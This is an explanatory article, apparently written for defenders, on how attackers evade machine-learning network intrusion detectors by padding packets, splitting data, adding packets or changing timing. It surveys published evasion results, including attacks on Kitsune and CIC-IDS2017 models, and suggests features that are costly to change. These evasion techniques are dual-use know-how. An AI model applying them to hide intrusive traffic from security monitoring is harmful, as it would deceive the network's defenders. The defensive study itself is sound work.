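# Traffic features that make machine-learning intrusion detectors easy to evade, and how to choose features an attacker cannot cheaply change

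## How a learned detector reads traffic and what an attacker can change

A network intrusion detector monitors the traffic passing some point in a network and raises an alert when the traffic looks like an attack. The first detectors compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns that analysts wrote to identify known attacks. Many newer detectors add a machine-learning model or rely on one entirely. The model classifies traffic using a row of numbers computed from it, called features, such as the mean packet size and the length of the connection. The attacker controls many of these features and can change some of them with almost no effort.

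Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that signatures raise few false alarms because each one describes a known attack, but they miss new attacks and go out of date quickly. The usual alternative, anomaly detection, models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks if they change behaviour enough to measure, but it raises more false alarms. A learned detector can work this way, or it can train on labelled examples of both attack and benign traffic. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, recount that early detectors read the contents of packets. That takes heavy computation and fails on encrypted traffic, so designers turned to summaries of whole exchanges.

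### From packets to an alert

Suppose an attacker controls a laptop inside a company and uses it to try a few passwords on the login server. The laptop sends six packets totalling 900 bytes, the server answers with four packets totalling 2,100 bytes, and the exchange lasts two seconds. The detector captures this traffic, extracts features from it and classifies it, following the three stages described in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

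A sensor first copies the ten packets. The extractor then groups them into a flow, a single record that summarises all packets in one exchange between two endpoints. The laptop opened the connection, so its packets count as forward and the server's as backward. The extractor uses the record to compute features such as a mean forward packet size of 150 bytes, three forward packets per second, and five packets per second overall. Most detectors rescale these values before passing them to the model, which returns a label or a score. A bad enough result puts an alert on the security staff's console, but the detector sends nothing back to the laptop whatever the result.

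The features fall into five families.

| Family | Typical features | In the login example |
|---|---|---|
| Size and volume | packets and bytes in each direction; mean, maximum and spread of packet size | 6 packets and 900 bytes forward |
| Timing | duration; inter-arrival time (the gap between two successive packets); packets per second | 2 seconds, 5 packets per second |
| Header and protocol fields | port, transport protocol, counts of TCP flags (one-bit markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection) | TCP, to the login service's port |
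| Request content | length, structure and wording of what the client asks for | the passwords tried, unreadable if encrypted |
| Counts across many connections | recent packets or connections from one source | the laptop's other attempts in the last minute |

Most research on evasion does not consider the content of requests. Han and colleagues note that detectors that ignore content suit attacks that depend on volume or repetition, such as flooding, scanning, password guessing and botnets (networks of infected machines under one controller). These detectors are not meant to catch an SQL injection, which does its damage through the text of a single database query.

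### The two extractors and the usual datasets

CICFlowMeter produces one record per flow. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page, the first packet fixes which direction is forward, and the program calculates more than 80 statistics, many of them separately for each direction. A TCP flow usually ends when a closing packet arrives. UDP has no such packet, so a UDP flow ends on a timeout, for instance after 600 seconds. The operator chooses that timeout, so two installations can turn the same packets into different records.

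Kitsune (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018), a detector designed for cheap routers, computes new features for every packet. For each stream of values, its extractor, AfterImage, stores a weight $w$, a sum $LS$ and a sum of squares $SS$ rather than a window of old packets. When a packet arrives $t$ seconds after the last one, AfterImage multiplies all three by $2^{-\lambda t}$ and then adds the new value, so the mean is always $LS/w$ and the spread can be calculated using $SS$. With $\lambda = 1$, a packet from one second ago counts half as much as a new one, and one from two seconds ago counts a quarter as much. AfterImage keeps these statistics for all traffic from the sender's combined hardware and network address, for all traffic from the network address alone, for the pair of machines, and for the single connection. This gives 23 features: sixteen on packet size, four on packet count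 and three on the gaps between packets. AfterImage computes them for five values of $\lambda$, from 5 down to 0.01, for a total of 115.

Kitsune passes these features to a set of autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce normal input. They reproduce unfamiliar input badly, and Kitsune raises an alert when the error exceeds the largest error from training multiplied by a sensitivity factor. A connection's CICFlowMeter record depends almost entirely on that connection's own packets, whereas a packet's Kitsune features also depend on what the same machine sent before it. An attacker who changes one packet to evade Kitsune therefore also changes the features of the packets that follow.

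CICFlowMeter also generated the features in two of the most common public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization* (Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2018) introduced CIC-IDS2017, which covers flooding, password guessing, port scans, botnets, infiltration and web attacks. The web attacks include SQL injection, but the flow features contain none of the query's text, so a model can separate those flows only by sizes, timings and header fields. Its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, is larger. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* page lists seven attack scenarios, 50 attacking machines, and a victim organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers. UNSW-NB15 comes from the University of New South Wales. The Czech Technical University in Prague released the botnet collection CTU-13, and its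 Malware Capture Facility records machines infected with real malware. Apruzzese and colleagues regard KDD99, which the earliest evasion studies relied on, as outdated and welcome such datasets as replacements. The newer datasets also have flaws, and some recent work uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017.

### Evasion and the attacker's position

Evasion means changing an attack so that a detector labels it benign while the attack still works. It happens after the detector is trained, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

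Much of the research assumes an attacker with more power than a real one would have. Apruzzese and colleagues classify attackers by their "power" over five things: the training data, the feature set, the trained model, the detector's answers to traffic the attacker submits (an "oracle"), and the depth of manipulation (whether the attacker changes the traffic itself or the feature values). They assume the attacker already has a foothold on a machine in the network, like the laptop above.

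The training data and the model are the hardest for an attacker to get. They sit on restricted machines or with a vendor, and an intruder who could reach them would have better uses for that access than subtle evasion. The detector's outputs are nearly as hard to get, because alerts go to a console that only the defenders read, and every trial sends more suspicious traffic across the network. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways an attacker might still get them. If the detector is coupled to automatic blocking, the attacker can see which connections it blocks. The attacker could also break into the detector's logs, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it in private, though without knowing how the target has configured it. They contrast this with a phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which anyone could query for free as often as they liked. Researchers used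 its answers to lower one page's malicious score from 0.99 to 0.45.

An outsider can guess part of the feature set, because all these detectors compute similar quantities from the same kind of packets. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. They think someone of average skill could do this with few resources.

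elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, are more sceptical. Without the feature list and the preprocessing, they argue, an attacker does not know what to change or by how much, and a guess from popular datasets may be wrong. Han and colleagues counter that designers often publish their features. Which side is right probably varies from one detector to the next. A team that trains on CICFlowMeter's standard output uses a list that anyone can look up, while a team with private features and its own scaling leaves the attacker guessing.

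Researchers disagree less about what an attacker can change. In Han and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can alter only traffic from machines under their control, and only with acceptable overhead. The attack must also still work after the changes. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that a receiver discards packets whose headers contradict their contents, and that editing the contents can remove what made the traffic harmful.

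### Feature space and problem space

Researchers test evasion in two ways. A feature-space attack edits the model's input numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes real traffic, from which the extractor then computes the features. Apruzzese and colleagues use duration as an example. In feature space, the tester replaces the duration in the flow record with a larger number. In problem space, the malware has to communicate more slowly so that the exported record shows a longer duration. Only someone who controls the extractor could carry out a feature-space attack against a live detector, yet few of the studies that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, up to March 2021, changed real traffic.

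The first kind is popular because it is easy, and because turning feature values back into packets is hard. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. They write extraction as a function $\varphi$ that maps an object $z$, here a stretch of traffic, to a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. Usually $\varphi$ cannot be inverted. Any six packets that total 900 bytes have a mean of 150, so the mean does not determine the packets. Other vectors match no traffic at all. For example, six forward packets that total 900 bytes cannot have a mean of 200, but a program that edits features independently can easily produce that record. Han and colleagues add that $\varphi$ is not differentiable for network traffic, so an attacker can work out which change in feature values would help most but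 cannot use calculus to translate it into edits to packets.

What the attacker gets in practice is an approximation. Let $\delta$ be the desired change in the features and $T$ the change the attacker makes to the traffic. Then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side-effect features, the ones that move because valid traffic does not allow the wanted change alone. Pierazzi and colleagues stress that $\eta$ follows no helpful direction. It may push the verdict further towards benign or back towards attack, and the attacker generally cannot compute which in advance. They also require $T$ to meet four conditions: the attacker must be able to perform it, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human inspector, and it must survive whatever cleaning happens before the model runs.

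Their experiments concern Android malware, but one of their proofs is also useful for assessing network detectors. It shows that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits. So if no permitted edit to the feature values fools the model, no change to the traffic will either, as long as the permitted edits include everything real traffic could produce. A successful feature-space attack doesn't prove that an attack with real traffic is possible, because the feature vector that fooled the model may not correspond to any traffic.

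### Four degrees of control

So the value of a feature-space test hangs on which edits it permits, and that depends on how far the attacker controls each feature.

The attacker sets some features directly. For example, the attacker can make the packets the laptop sends larger by padding them with a few extra bytes. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) give padding and added delay as their standard examples of changes that leave an attack intact.

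Other features change only as a side effect of what the attacker changes directly. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) lists formulas for several of them. For example, forward packets per second is the forward packet count times $10^6$, divided by the duration in microseconds. If the laptop spaces out its password attempts so that the same ten packets take four seconds instead of two, the forward rate falls from 3 to 1.5 packets per second, and the whole flow's byte rate falls from 1,500 to 750 bytes per second.

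The mean size of the server's packets is harder for the attacker to change. Sending a different request from the laptop may produce a longer or shorter answer, but the server controls the answer. elShehaby and Matrawy therefore count backward features among those an attacker can hardly change. That holds when the server is the victim. When malware on an infected machine contacts the attacker's own server, the attacker controls both sides and can set the backward features as easily as the forward ones.

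The attack's purpose fixes the remaining features. The laptop could change the feature by connecting to a different address, but then it would no longer be attacking the login server. elShehaby and Matrawy note that most features can be altered somehow, and they call a feature non-perturbable if altering it would break the connection or defeat the attack. They use this distinction to build a score between 0 and 1 for how easily an attacker can change a feature.

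Studies differ on which features an attacker can change. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing defences, also has four groups, but one contains features that can be determined only from the actual packets, and its tests do not alter these. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) treats source-side flag counts as directly controllable and adds a class for totals that an attacker can influence by repeating behaviour across flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) treats flag counts and all backward statistics as fixed and counts 42 of the 82 features in CIC-IDS2017 as controllable, whereas *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* allows the attacker to change the number of backward packets.

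The figure of 42 could be higher or lower. It includes the mean packet length over the whole flow, which also depends on the server's packets. It leaves out the forward initial window size, which the sender's operating system sets. It also leaves out backward packets per second, even though that rate depends on duration, which is on the controllable list. If the laptop stretches its attempts from two seconds to four, the rate of the server's four packets falls from two per second to one. A test that lengthens the flow without changing the backward rate therefore produces a record that no traffic could generate.

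## Packet-size and volume features

Size and volume features depend on one another, as duration and rate do, because nearly all of them are calculated from the sizes of the forward and backward packets and the length of the exchange. An attacker who adds bytes to a few packets therefore changes many features at once.

### What the features measure

Suppose a client sends $m$ packets of $f_1,\dots,f_m$ bytes, the server answers with $n$ packets of $b_1,\dots,b_n$ bytes, and the exchange lasts $D$ seconds. The forward total, mean and spread (standard deviation) are

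$$F=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i,\qquad \bar f=\frac{F}{m},\qquad s_f=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(f_i-\bar f)^2}.$$

The forward minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest $f_i$. The backward features apply the same formulas to the server's packets, whose sizes total $B$. Combining both directions gives the byte rate $(F+B)/D$, the packet rate $(m+n)/D$, and a mean and spread of packet size over all $m+n$ packets.

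The ratio of received to sent data is $B/F$. CICFlowMeter's "Down/Up Ratio" is cruder. It divides the number of backward packets by the number of forward packets and drops the fraction, according to the formulas that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A client that sends ten packets and receives eight gets a ratio of 0, and one that sends ten and receives twelve gets 1. Sending three more packets lowers the second client's ratio to 0 but doesn't change the first client's.

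Extractors also differ in their conventions. Some divide by $m-1$ instead of $m$ when computing the spread, and some include headers in packet size, while others count only the payload. UNSW-NB15 records a separate rate for each direction, in bits per second. Anyone comparing results across datasets has to check these conventions first, because the same padding can change two features with the same name by different amounts.

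### Padding, splitting and extra packets

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed published attacks that change real traffic and found the same few techniques in most of them. For size and volume, these are padding packets with meaningless bytes, splitting data over more packets, and sending extra packets. They call the features that these attacks move most often "the usual suspects": forward packet length, forward payload size and forward inter-arrival time.

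The table shows how each technique changes a two-second flow with ten forward packets of 60 bytes and eight replies of 500 bytes, assuming that the server's replies and the duration stay the same. Byte counts include only the data inside the packets.

| Feature | Original | Pad four packets by 100 bytes | Split every forward packet in half | Add five packets of 20 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
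| Forward total (bytes) | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |
| Forward mean | 60 | 100 | 30 | 47 |
| Forward minimum | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Forward maximum | 60 | 160 | 30 | 60 |
| Forward spread | 0 | 49 | 0 | 19 |
| Bytes per second | 2,300 | 2,500 | 2,300 | 2,350 |
| Packets per second | 9 | 9 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Received/sent bytes | 6.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Mean over all packets | 256 | 278 | 164 | 204 |
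| Spread over all packets | 219 | 202 | 212 | 216 |

The attacker adds 400 bytes of padding, which is two thirds of what the client originally sent but under 9% of the whole flow. The minimum forward packet size stays at 60 bytes because six packets keep their original size. To raise it, the attacker would have to pad every packet smaller than the new minimum. This is difficult in most TCP flows because the connection opens with packets that normally carry no data. An extractor that ignores headers therefore records a minimum of zero, and padding later packets cannot raise it.

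An attacker who splits every packet into two equal parts halves the mean, minimum and maximum packet size without adding any data. If the extractor counts headers, however, each extra packet adds at least 40 bytes over TCP and IPv4, so the total forward bytes rise. TCP reassembles the data at the other end, but UDP treats each packet as a separate message, so splitting one may break the message.

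Extra packets can also change the backward features. If the server acknowledges each of the five added packets with an empty packet, the backward count rises from 8 to 13 and the mean backward size falls from 500 to 308 bytes. The attacker has then changed a feature that the previous section counted as hard to change, without controlling the server. Raising the backward mean is harder, because the server would have to send larger replies.

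### Adding is easier than taking away

Every change in the table either raises the forward total or leaves it the same. To lower it, the attacker has to send less than 600 bytes, and a login attempt still needs a username and a password. Similarly, a flood needs a large volume of traffic, and someone stealing a file has to send the file out. The attacker may be able to save some bytes by compressing the file or trimming a wordy request, but the attack still needs a minimum number of bytes to achieve its purpose. Padding has no comparable limit, because an attacker who reaches the maximum packet size the network carries can put more bytes in another packet.

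Averages and ratios do not have this protection. The attacker can raise the mean forward packet size by padding packets or lower it by splitting them. Slowing the attack, which is a timing change, lowers the rates. Dividing the attack among more connections lowers each flow's total, but it raises the counts across connections that some detectors also use.

Whether a model flags low or high values of a feature therefore matters as much as which feature it uses. Suppose two detectors use $F$. One flags clients that send unusually little data, because password guessing produces short flows. The other flags clients that send an unusually large amount, because that suggests data theft. A few hundred bytes of padding may be enough to evade the first, but to evade the second, the attacker must steal less, steal more slowly or use more connections.

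### Side-effect features at work

An attacker who pads the four packets may want to change only their mean size, but the padding also changes the forward total, maximum, spread, byte rate and received-to-sent ratio, as well as the mean and spread over all packets. These side-effect features do not all move in the same direction. The forward spread rises from 0 to 49, while the spread over all packets falls from 219 to 202 because the larger forward packets are closer in size to the replies. If the model associates uneven forward packets with attacks, the padding may raise the flow's score even though the new mean looks more benign.

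The attacker has some choice among side effects. Padding all ten packets by 40 bytes also gives a total of 1,000 and a mean of 100, but the minimum and maximum both become 100 and the spread stays at zero. When all the original packets have the same size and the attacker pads a fraction $q$ of them by $p$ bytes each, the new spread is

$$s_f=p\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

which is largest when the attacker pads half of them. But using this choice well requires knowing which features the model reads and how it weighs them.

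elShehaby and Matrawy, who prefer the term "collateral damage features", worked out which features each published technique could affect. For padding alone, they list eleven in the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and five in UNSW-NB15. They based the lists on their knowledge of the field and their reading of the attack papers rather than on measurement, and the first list is too short. It omits the mean and spread over all packets, which the dataset also contains and which both move in the example.

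### Universal perturbations: edit five features, recompute the rest

Tests that edit feature values directly have to imitate these side effects. One recent approach, by Zhang and colleagues, adds the same fixed change, called a universal perturbation, to every attack record. They built the perturbation from five basic features: forward packets, backward packets, forward bytes, backward bytes and duration. They then recomputed eight others, including the packet and byte rates, the average packet sizes and the Down/Up Ratio, and left the rest of the record unchanged.

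The target was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct label. It classified 99.78% of test records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 correctly. The attacker in this test knows the whole model and can calculate which direction of change makes a record look more benign. The procedure starts with a change of zero and goes through a random 0.1% of the training records. Whenever the current change doesn't alter a record's classification, the procedure adds a step towards "benign" in the five features and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The features are scaled from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.03 lets each of the five move by up to 3% of its range in the dataset.

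Zhang and colleagues report miss rates, the share of all attacks that the model labels benign. The original model made so few errors that the miss rate is within about half a percentage point of the evasion rate. Their basic method raised the miss rate to about 35% at a budget of 0.025 and 40% near 0.04. A second version, which rewards changes that dominate the model's output regardless of the record they are added to, raised it to about 90% at a budget of 0.03.

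*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, published in 2026 by largely the same team, uses the same five features and formulas but limits the combined size of the change. At a budget of 0.09, or about 0.04 per feature if divided evenly, its new method and the best 2025 method both produced a miss rate of 72%. At larger budgets, the new method produced higher miss rates than the 2025 one. It worked best overall when it gave extra weight to only the three most influential features. Its miss rate was about 78% on UNSW-NB15 and about 43% on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDD99, where the budget range was three times as wide. Changes calculated against one model also worked to some extent against others, but these tests still edited feature values rather than traffic.

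The models clearly depend heavily on a few size, volume and duration features. It is much less certain that an attacker could produce the altered records used in the test. Recomputing eight features is better than editing each one independently, but the test still leaves the forward maximum and spread unchanged if the model uses them. In the padding example, it would raise the forward total for the ten packets to 1,000 and the average to 100 while leaving the maximum at 60, which is impossible because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

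The limits on the five basic features are also loose. Each has to stay within the range found in the dataset, but the forward total can still fall below what the attack needs. A budget that looks small after scaling can also be large for a short flow. If the largest forward total in a dataset were 10 million bytes, 3% of the range would be 300,000 bytes, or 500 times what the client in the example sends. An attacker could send that much, but the change would not be small.

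Two of the five features also describe the server's packets, so the results are more relevant to botnet traffic than to attacks on someone else's server. Even low miss rates in such a test would not fully show that a detector can withstand padding, because the test omits the combinations of mean, maximum and spread that real padding produces.

### Blind padding of captured traffic

A more realistic test changes the packets and lets the extractor recompute every feature. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) designed such a test using "blind" changes, made by an attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it. They studied how these changes combine with concept drift, the gradual change in traffic that makes a trained model out of date. The changes generally lowered detection under drift, but in some cases they worked against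 the attacker. This could be due to side effects, which an attacker cannot control without seeing the model.

elShehaby and Matrawy reran the padding attack with the published code, on captures from the Malware Capture Facility. The code adds a few random bytes to UDP packets. For TCP it pads only packets with the PSH flag, which asks the receiver to pass data to the application immediately. It keeps each packet below its maximum length and recalculates the checksum so that the packet remains valid. The researchers then turned the padded captures into flow records and tested four models, before applying any defence.

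| Model | Attacks detected before padding | Evasion, TCP | Evasion, UDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 99.7% | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 0% | 38.4% |
| Random forest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain neural network | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |

In their evasion figures, they count a success only if the model had classified the original sample correctly, but they divide by all attempts, including samples the model had already missed. This makes almost no difference because the detection rate is so high.

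All four models performed almost equally well on the original traffic, so their accuracy there did not predict which ones padding would fool. How the models decide explains part of the gap. The support vector machine is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The same change in the features therefore moves every flow's score by the same amount, and every flow close enough to the boundary crosses it. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which compares features with fixed thresholds. Raising a mean from 60 to 100 affects only the comparisons with thresholds between those values, and the forest's answer changes only if enough trees change theirs. This does not explain why the convolutional network failed on UDP while the plain network did not. The attack may have worked less well on TCP because it pads fewer TCP packets.

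The zero evasion rates apply to one kind of small, untargeted padding. Larger padding, or padding combined with extra packets, could cross thresholds that this test did not reach. When elShehaby and Matrawy removed the features that are easy to change, evasion fell to zero for the other two models as well.

The test also edits recorded traffic, so the machine at the other end never received the padded packets. A valid checksum guarantees that the network will accept a packet, but the program that reads it may still reject the random bytes. An attacker who also wrote the receiving program can make it ignore them, but one who is talking to a victim's server has to find a place in the message where extra bytes do no harm. Changing traffic at its source would show whether the receiving program accepts the padding. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) defines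 such "host-space" perturbations as a separate category.

### Botnets: small additions against random forests

Random forests have done worse against changes aimed at the features they use. Apruzzese and Colajanni (2018), in *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples*, trained a random forest on a public dataset of real, labelled traffic to separate botnet flows from benign ones. They found that attackers could easily evade the detector by making slight, targeted changes to the botnet's network activity.

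*Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of attack. Malware on an infected machine inside a large organisation communicates with a control server outside. The attacker does not know the detector's algorithm or features but assumes that its training data included the same malware or a close relative. The attacker therefore slightly increases the traffic's duration and the number of bytes and packets exchanged, so that it looks less like the training data. These changes do not affect what the malware does. The experiments used CTU-13, which contains 13 captures of botnets from six malware families, mixed with normal traffic from a network of hundreds of machines.

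These are nearly the same quantities that the universal-perturbation studies edit. Here the attacker can plausibly change all of them, because either side can send a longer message or an extra packet and the other can discard the excess. All the changes are increases, so the attacker never has to send less than the malware needs. The changes add a little traffic and slow the exchange.

Differences between the two attacks help explain the contrast with the blind padding test. The blind attack adds a few bytes wherever it can, while the botnet attack also changes duration and packet counts and targets the features that flow detectors usually use. The datasets and exact models also differ, so the zero for the random forest is not evidence that random forests resist evasion in general.

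Geiginger and Zseby (2024), in *Evading Botnet Detection*, trained a random forest and a support vector machine using only features that remain available when traffic is encrypted. Both detected botnets well, but an attacker could still evade them by manipulating selected features of the attack flows. Encryption hides a packet's contents but leaves its approximate size and timing visible, so a detector for encrypted traffic has to rely more on features that the sender can change.

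## Timing features

An attacker can change the timing of traffic by waiting before sending the next packet. This adds no data and leaves the packets' contents, sizes and order unchanged, so the receiver usually treats them as before. The delays slow the attack, which matters a great deal for some attacks and hardly at all for others.

### Gaps, duration, and active and idle periods

Suppose a flow has $N$ packets that arrive at times $t_1,\dots,t_N$. The inter-arrival times are the gaps $g_i=t_{i+1}-t_i$. Flow extractors typically record their mean, spread, minimum and maximum, once for the whole flow and once for each direction. The flow's duration $D$ is the sum of its gaps, so

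$$\bar g=\frac{D}{N-1}.$$

A flow's duration and packet count determine its mean gap between packets. Similarly, elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening both the forward and the backward gaps. Tests that edit feature values can break these rules. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* puts each edited minimum, mean and maximum back in order, but a record's mean gap can still fail to match its duration.

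Some extractors also split a flow wherever a gap exceeds a threshold. The long gaps are idle periods, the stretches of traffic between them are active periods, and the features summarise the lengths of both. With a threshold of five seconds, a flow with one packet every four seconds for a minute has a single active period and no idle time. Adding just two seconds to each gap turns every gap into an idle period and leaves no more than one packet in any active period.

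Delays on the client's side usually lengthen the gaps between backward packets and lower the backward packet rate. Backward timing is therefore much easier to change than backward packet size, although the client can mostly only slow it down, since it can't make the server answer faster.

### Kitsune's decaying windows

Kitsune's statistics weight each packet by $2^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is its age in seconds, so $\lambda$ sets how long a change in timing affects them. Mirsky and colleagues describe the five values of $\lambda$ (5, 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.01) as windows covering the past 100 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds, 1.5 seconds, 10 seconds and one minute. The windows have no sharp cutoff, because a packet's weight halves every $1/\lambda$ seconds, which is 0.2 seconds in the shortest window and 100 seconds in the longest.

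The total weight $w$ acts as a measure of packet rate. If packets arrive at a steady gap of $g$ seconds, it settles at

$$w=1+2^{-\lambda g}+2^{-2\lambda g}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-2^{-\lambda g}}.$$

| Gap between packets | $w$ for $\lambda=5$ | $w$ for $\lambda=1$ | $w$ for $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.4 | 14.9 | 1,443 |
| 1 second | 1.03 | 2.0 | 145 |
| 10 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.9 |

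The weight can't fall below 1 when a packet has just arrived. An attacker who slows from ten packets per second to one brings the weight in the shortest window close to this minimum, but the weight in the longest window is still 145. A short pause barely lowers the longest window's weight, so the attacker has to stay slow for minutes.

Only seven of the 23 features in each window measure packet rates or gaps directly, but timing affects the others too. If a 1,000-byte packet arrives 0.1 seconds after a 100-byte packet, the mean packet size for $\lambda=1$ is 566 bytes. If it arrives after three seconds, the first packet has lost most of its weight and the mean is 900 bytes. An attacker can therefore shift most of Kitsune's 115 features, including packet-size features, by changing packet timing alone.

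### Why attack tools stand out

Automated tools often send traffic as fast as the program allows or on a fixed schedule. Han and colleagues replayed captures in which a password guesser made 60 attempts in 2.8 seconds and a port scanner sent 4,810 probes in 6.6 seconds. Another capture contained 8,500 scans in 0.8 seconds from Mirai, malware that infects cameras and other connected devices to form a botnet. A person can't type 21 passwords per second, so a model trained on such captures can separate attacks from benign traffic by speed alone.

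An attacker can often change those speeds in the tool's settings without making the attack fail. A correct password still works after a pause, and a slow scan finds the same open ports as a fast one. A model that relies on speed has therefore learned the settings someone used when the training traffic was recorded.

Some timing patterns come from the attack itself. In an example from Mirsky and colleagues, an attacker intercepts a surveillance camera's video stream, which can make the gaps between packets more uneven. The attacker can't remove the delay that relaying packets adds, but could even out the gaps by briefly holding some packets back.

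Regular timing is another sign of malware, but it doesn't prove an attack, because benign software also runs on timers, for instance to check for updates. Attackers can also disguise it easily. Suppose an infected machine contacts its control server every ten seconds. If the malware varies its waiting time, four successive gaps might be 7, 12, 9 and 16 seconds. The mean rises only from 10 to 11 seconds, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3.4, the minimum falls to 7 and the maximum rises to 16. A detector that looks for machine-like regularity no longer finds it, and the attacker is delayed by only four seconds in total.

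### What delay costs

How much a delay slows an attack depends on how many times the attacker has to repeat it. One extra second on each of 10,000 password guesses adds about 2.8 hours, and ten extra seconds add more than a day. For an attacker with a list of 60 likely passwords, each extra second per guess adds only one minute. Running ten connections in parallel reduces the 2.8 hours to about 17 minutes, but it raises the counts computed across connections.

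Delay weakens a flood much more, because the damage depends on its rate. Doubling every gap halves the traffic, so the attacker needs twice as many machines to make up for it. Delay has little effect on a quiet control channel. If malware contacts its server every ten minutes and varies each wait by up to three minutes, a command may arrive a few minutes late, which rarely matters to an attacker who plans to stay for weeks. Some denial-of-service attacks, unlike floods, are slow by design and hold many connections open by sending just enough to stop the server from closing them.

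Delay also has an upper limit. Han and colleagues note that long enough gaps make the connection time out. It has a lower limit too when a client needs the server's answer before it can send its next message.

### Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune

Han and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve with limits on how much time and how many packets the changes could add. Their attacker knows which features the detector uses but doesn't know the model or see its output. First, a pair of competing neural networks produces feature values that look benign while staying close to those of the original attack. Then a search program tries changes to the packets, extracts the features from each version and keeps the version closest to those benign-looking values. The search can change when packets are sent and inject extra packets that should not disturb the attack or provoke a response.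 Under the looser of two sets of limits, the attack may take up to five times as long and contain up to 50% more packets.

The experiments used six sets of recorded traffic. Three came from the data published with Kitsune: Mirai, fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) and a flood that abuses SSDP, a protocol devices use to find each other. The other three came from CIC-IDS2017. The evasion rates below are per packet and cover only packets from the original attack, not the injected ones.

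| Attack traffic | Evasion, all features known | Evasion, half known | Evasion, none known | Measured change in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% | 0.8 to 2.4 seconds |
| Fuzzing | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% | 3.8 to 2.9 seconds |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% | 6.6 to 26.9 seconds |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% | 39% less bandwidth |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 2.8 to 11.3 seconds |
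| Distributed flood | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% | 36% less bandwidth |

When the attacker knew all the features, evasion exceeded 97% on half of the traffic sets. The scan and the password guessing took about four times as long, but the attacker still waited less than half a minute. The scans found the same open devices and ports, and all the password attempts remained. The distributed flood lost over a third of its bandwidth and still had the lowest evasion rate. Kitsune's anomaly score for the flood fell by more than 99.99%, but it had started so far above the alert threshold that many packets still scored above it.

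Even an attacker who knew none of the detector's features did well with Mirai and fuzzing traffic. The attacker's search uses other features that detectors commonly rely on as a stand-in, and changes to these often change the real features too. This does not always work, and evasion fell by more than 60 percentage points for the port scan.

Han and colleagues also tested timing changes alone, spreading the packet times at random without injecting any packets. Against Kitsune, this gave an evasion rate of 63.28% for the Mirai traffic, compared with 99.42% for the optimised attack. For the distributed flood, the rates were 13.74% and 55.94%. The optimised attack's higher rates could come from better-chosen timing, the injected packets, or both. Han and colleagues found that injecting packets at random had no effect on any of the six sets, but packets placed carefully by a search may still help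 evasion.

Kitsune's model, as well as its features, makes it easy to evade. When five other models used the same features, random spreading let at most 15% of the Mirai traffic evade detection, and the optimised attack let 34% to 60% through. All five relied on the same timing information, but their decisions were less sensitive to the changes that random spreading produced.

Flow-level features from CICFlowMeter were somewhat harder to exploit. Averaged over six models, the optimised attack's evasion rate was 45% for Mirai and 37% for the distributed flood, compared with 56% and 57% for Kitsune's features. Results varied widely between models. For Mirai, evasion against Kitsune's autoencoders fell from 99% to 39% with flow-level features, but against a support vector machine it rose from 40% to 85%. Switching to flow records is therefore not a reliable defence. Han and colleagues' defence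 was to remove the features their attack exploited most.

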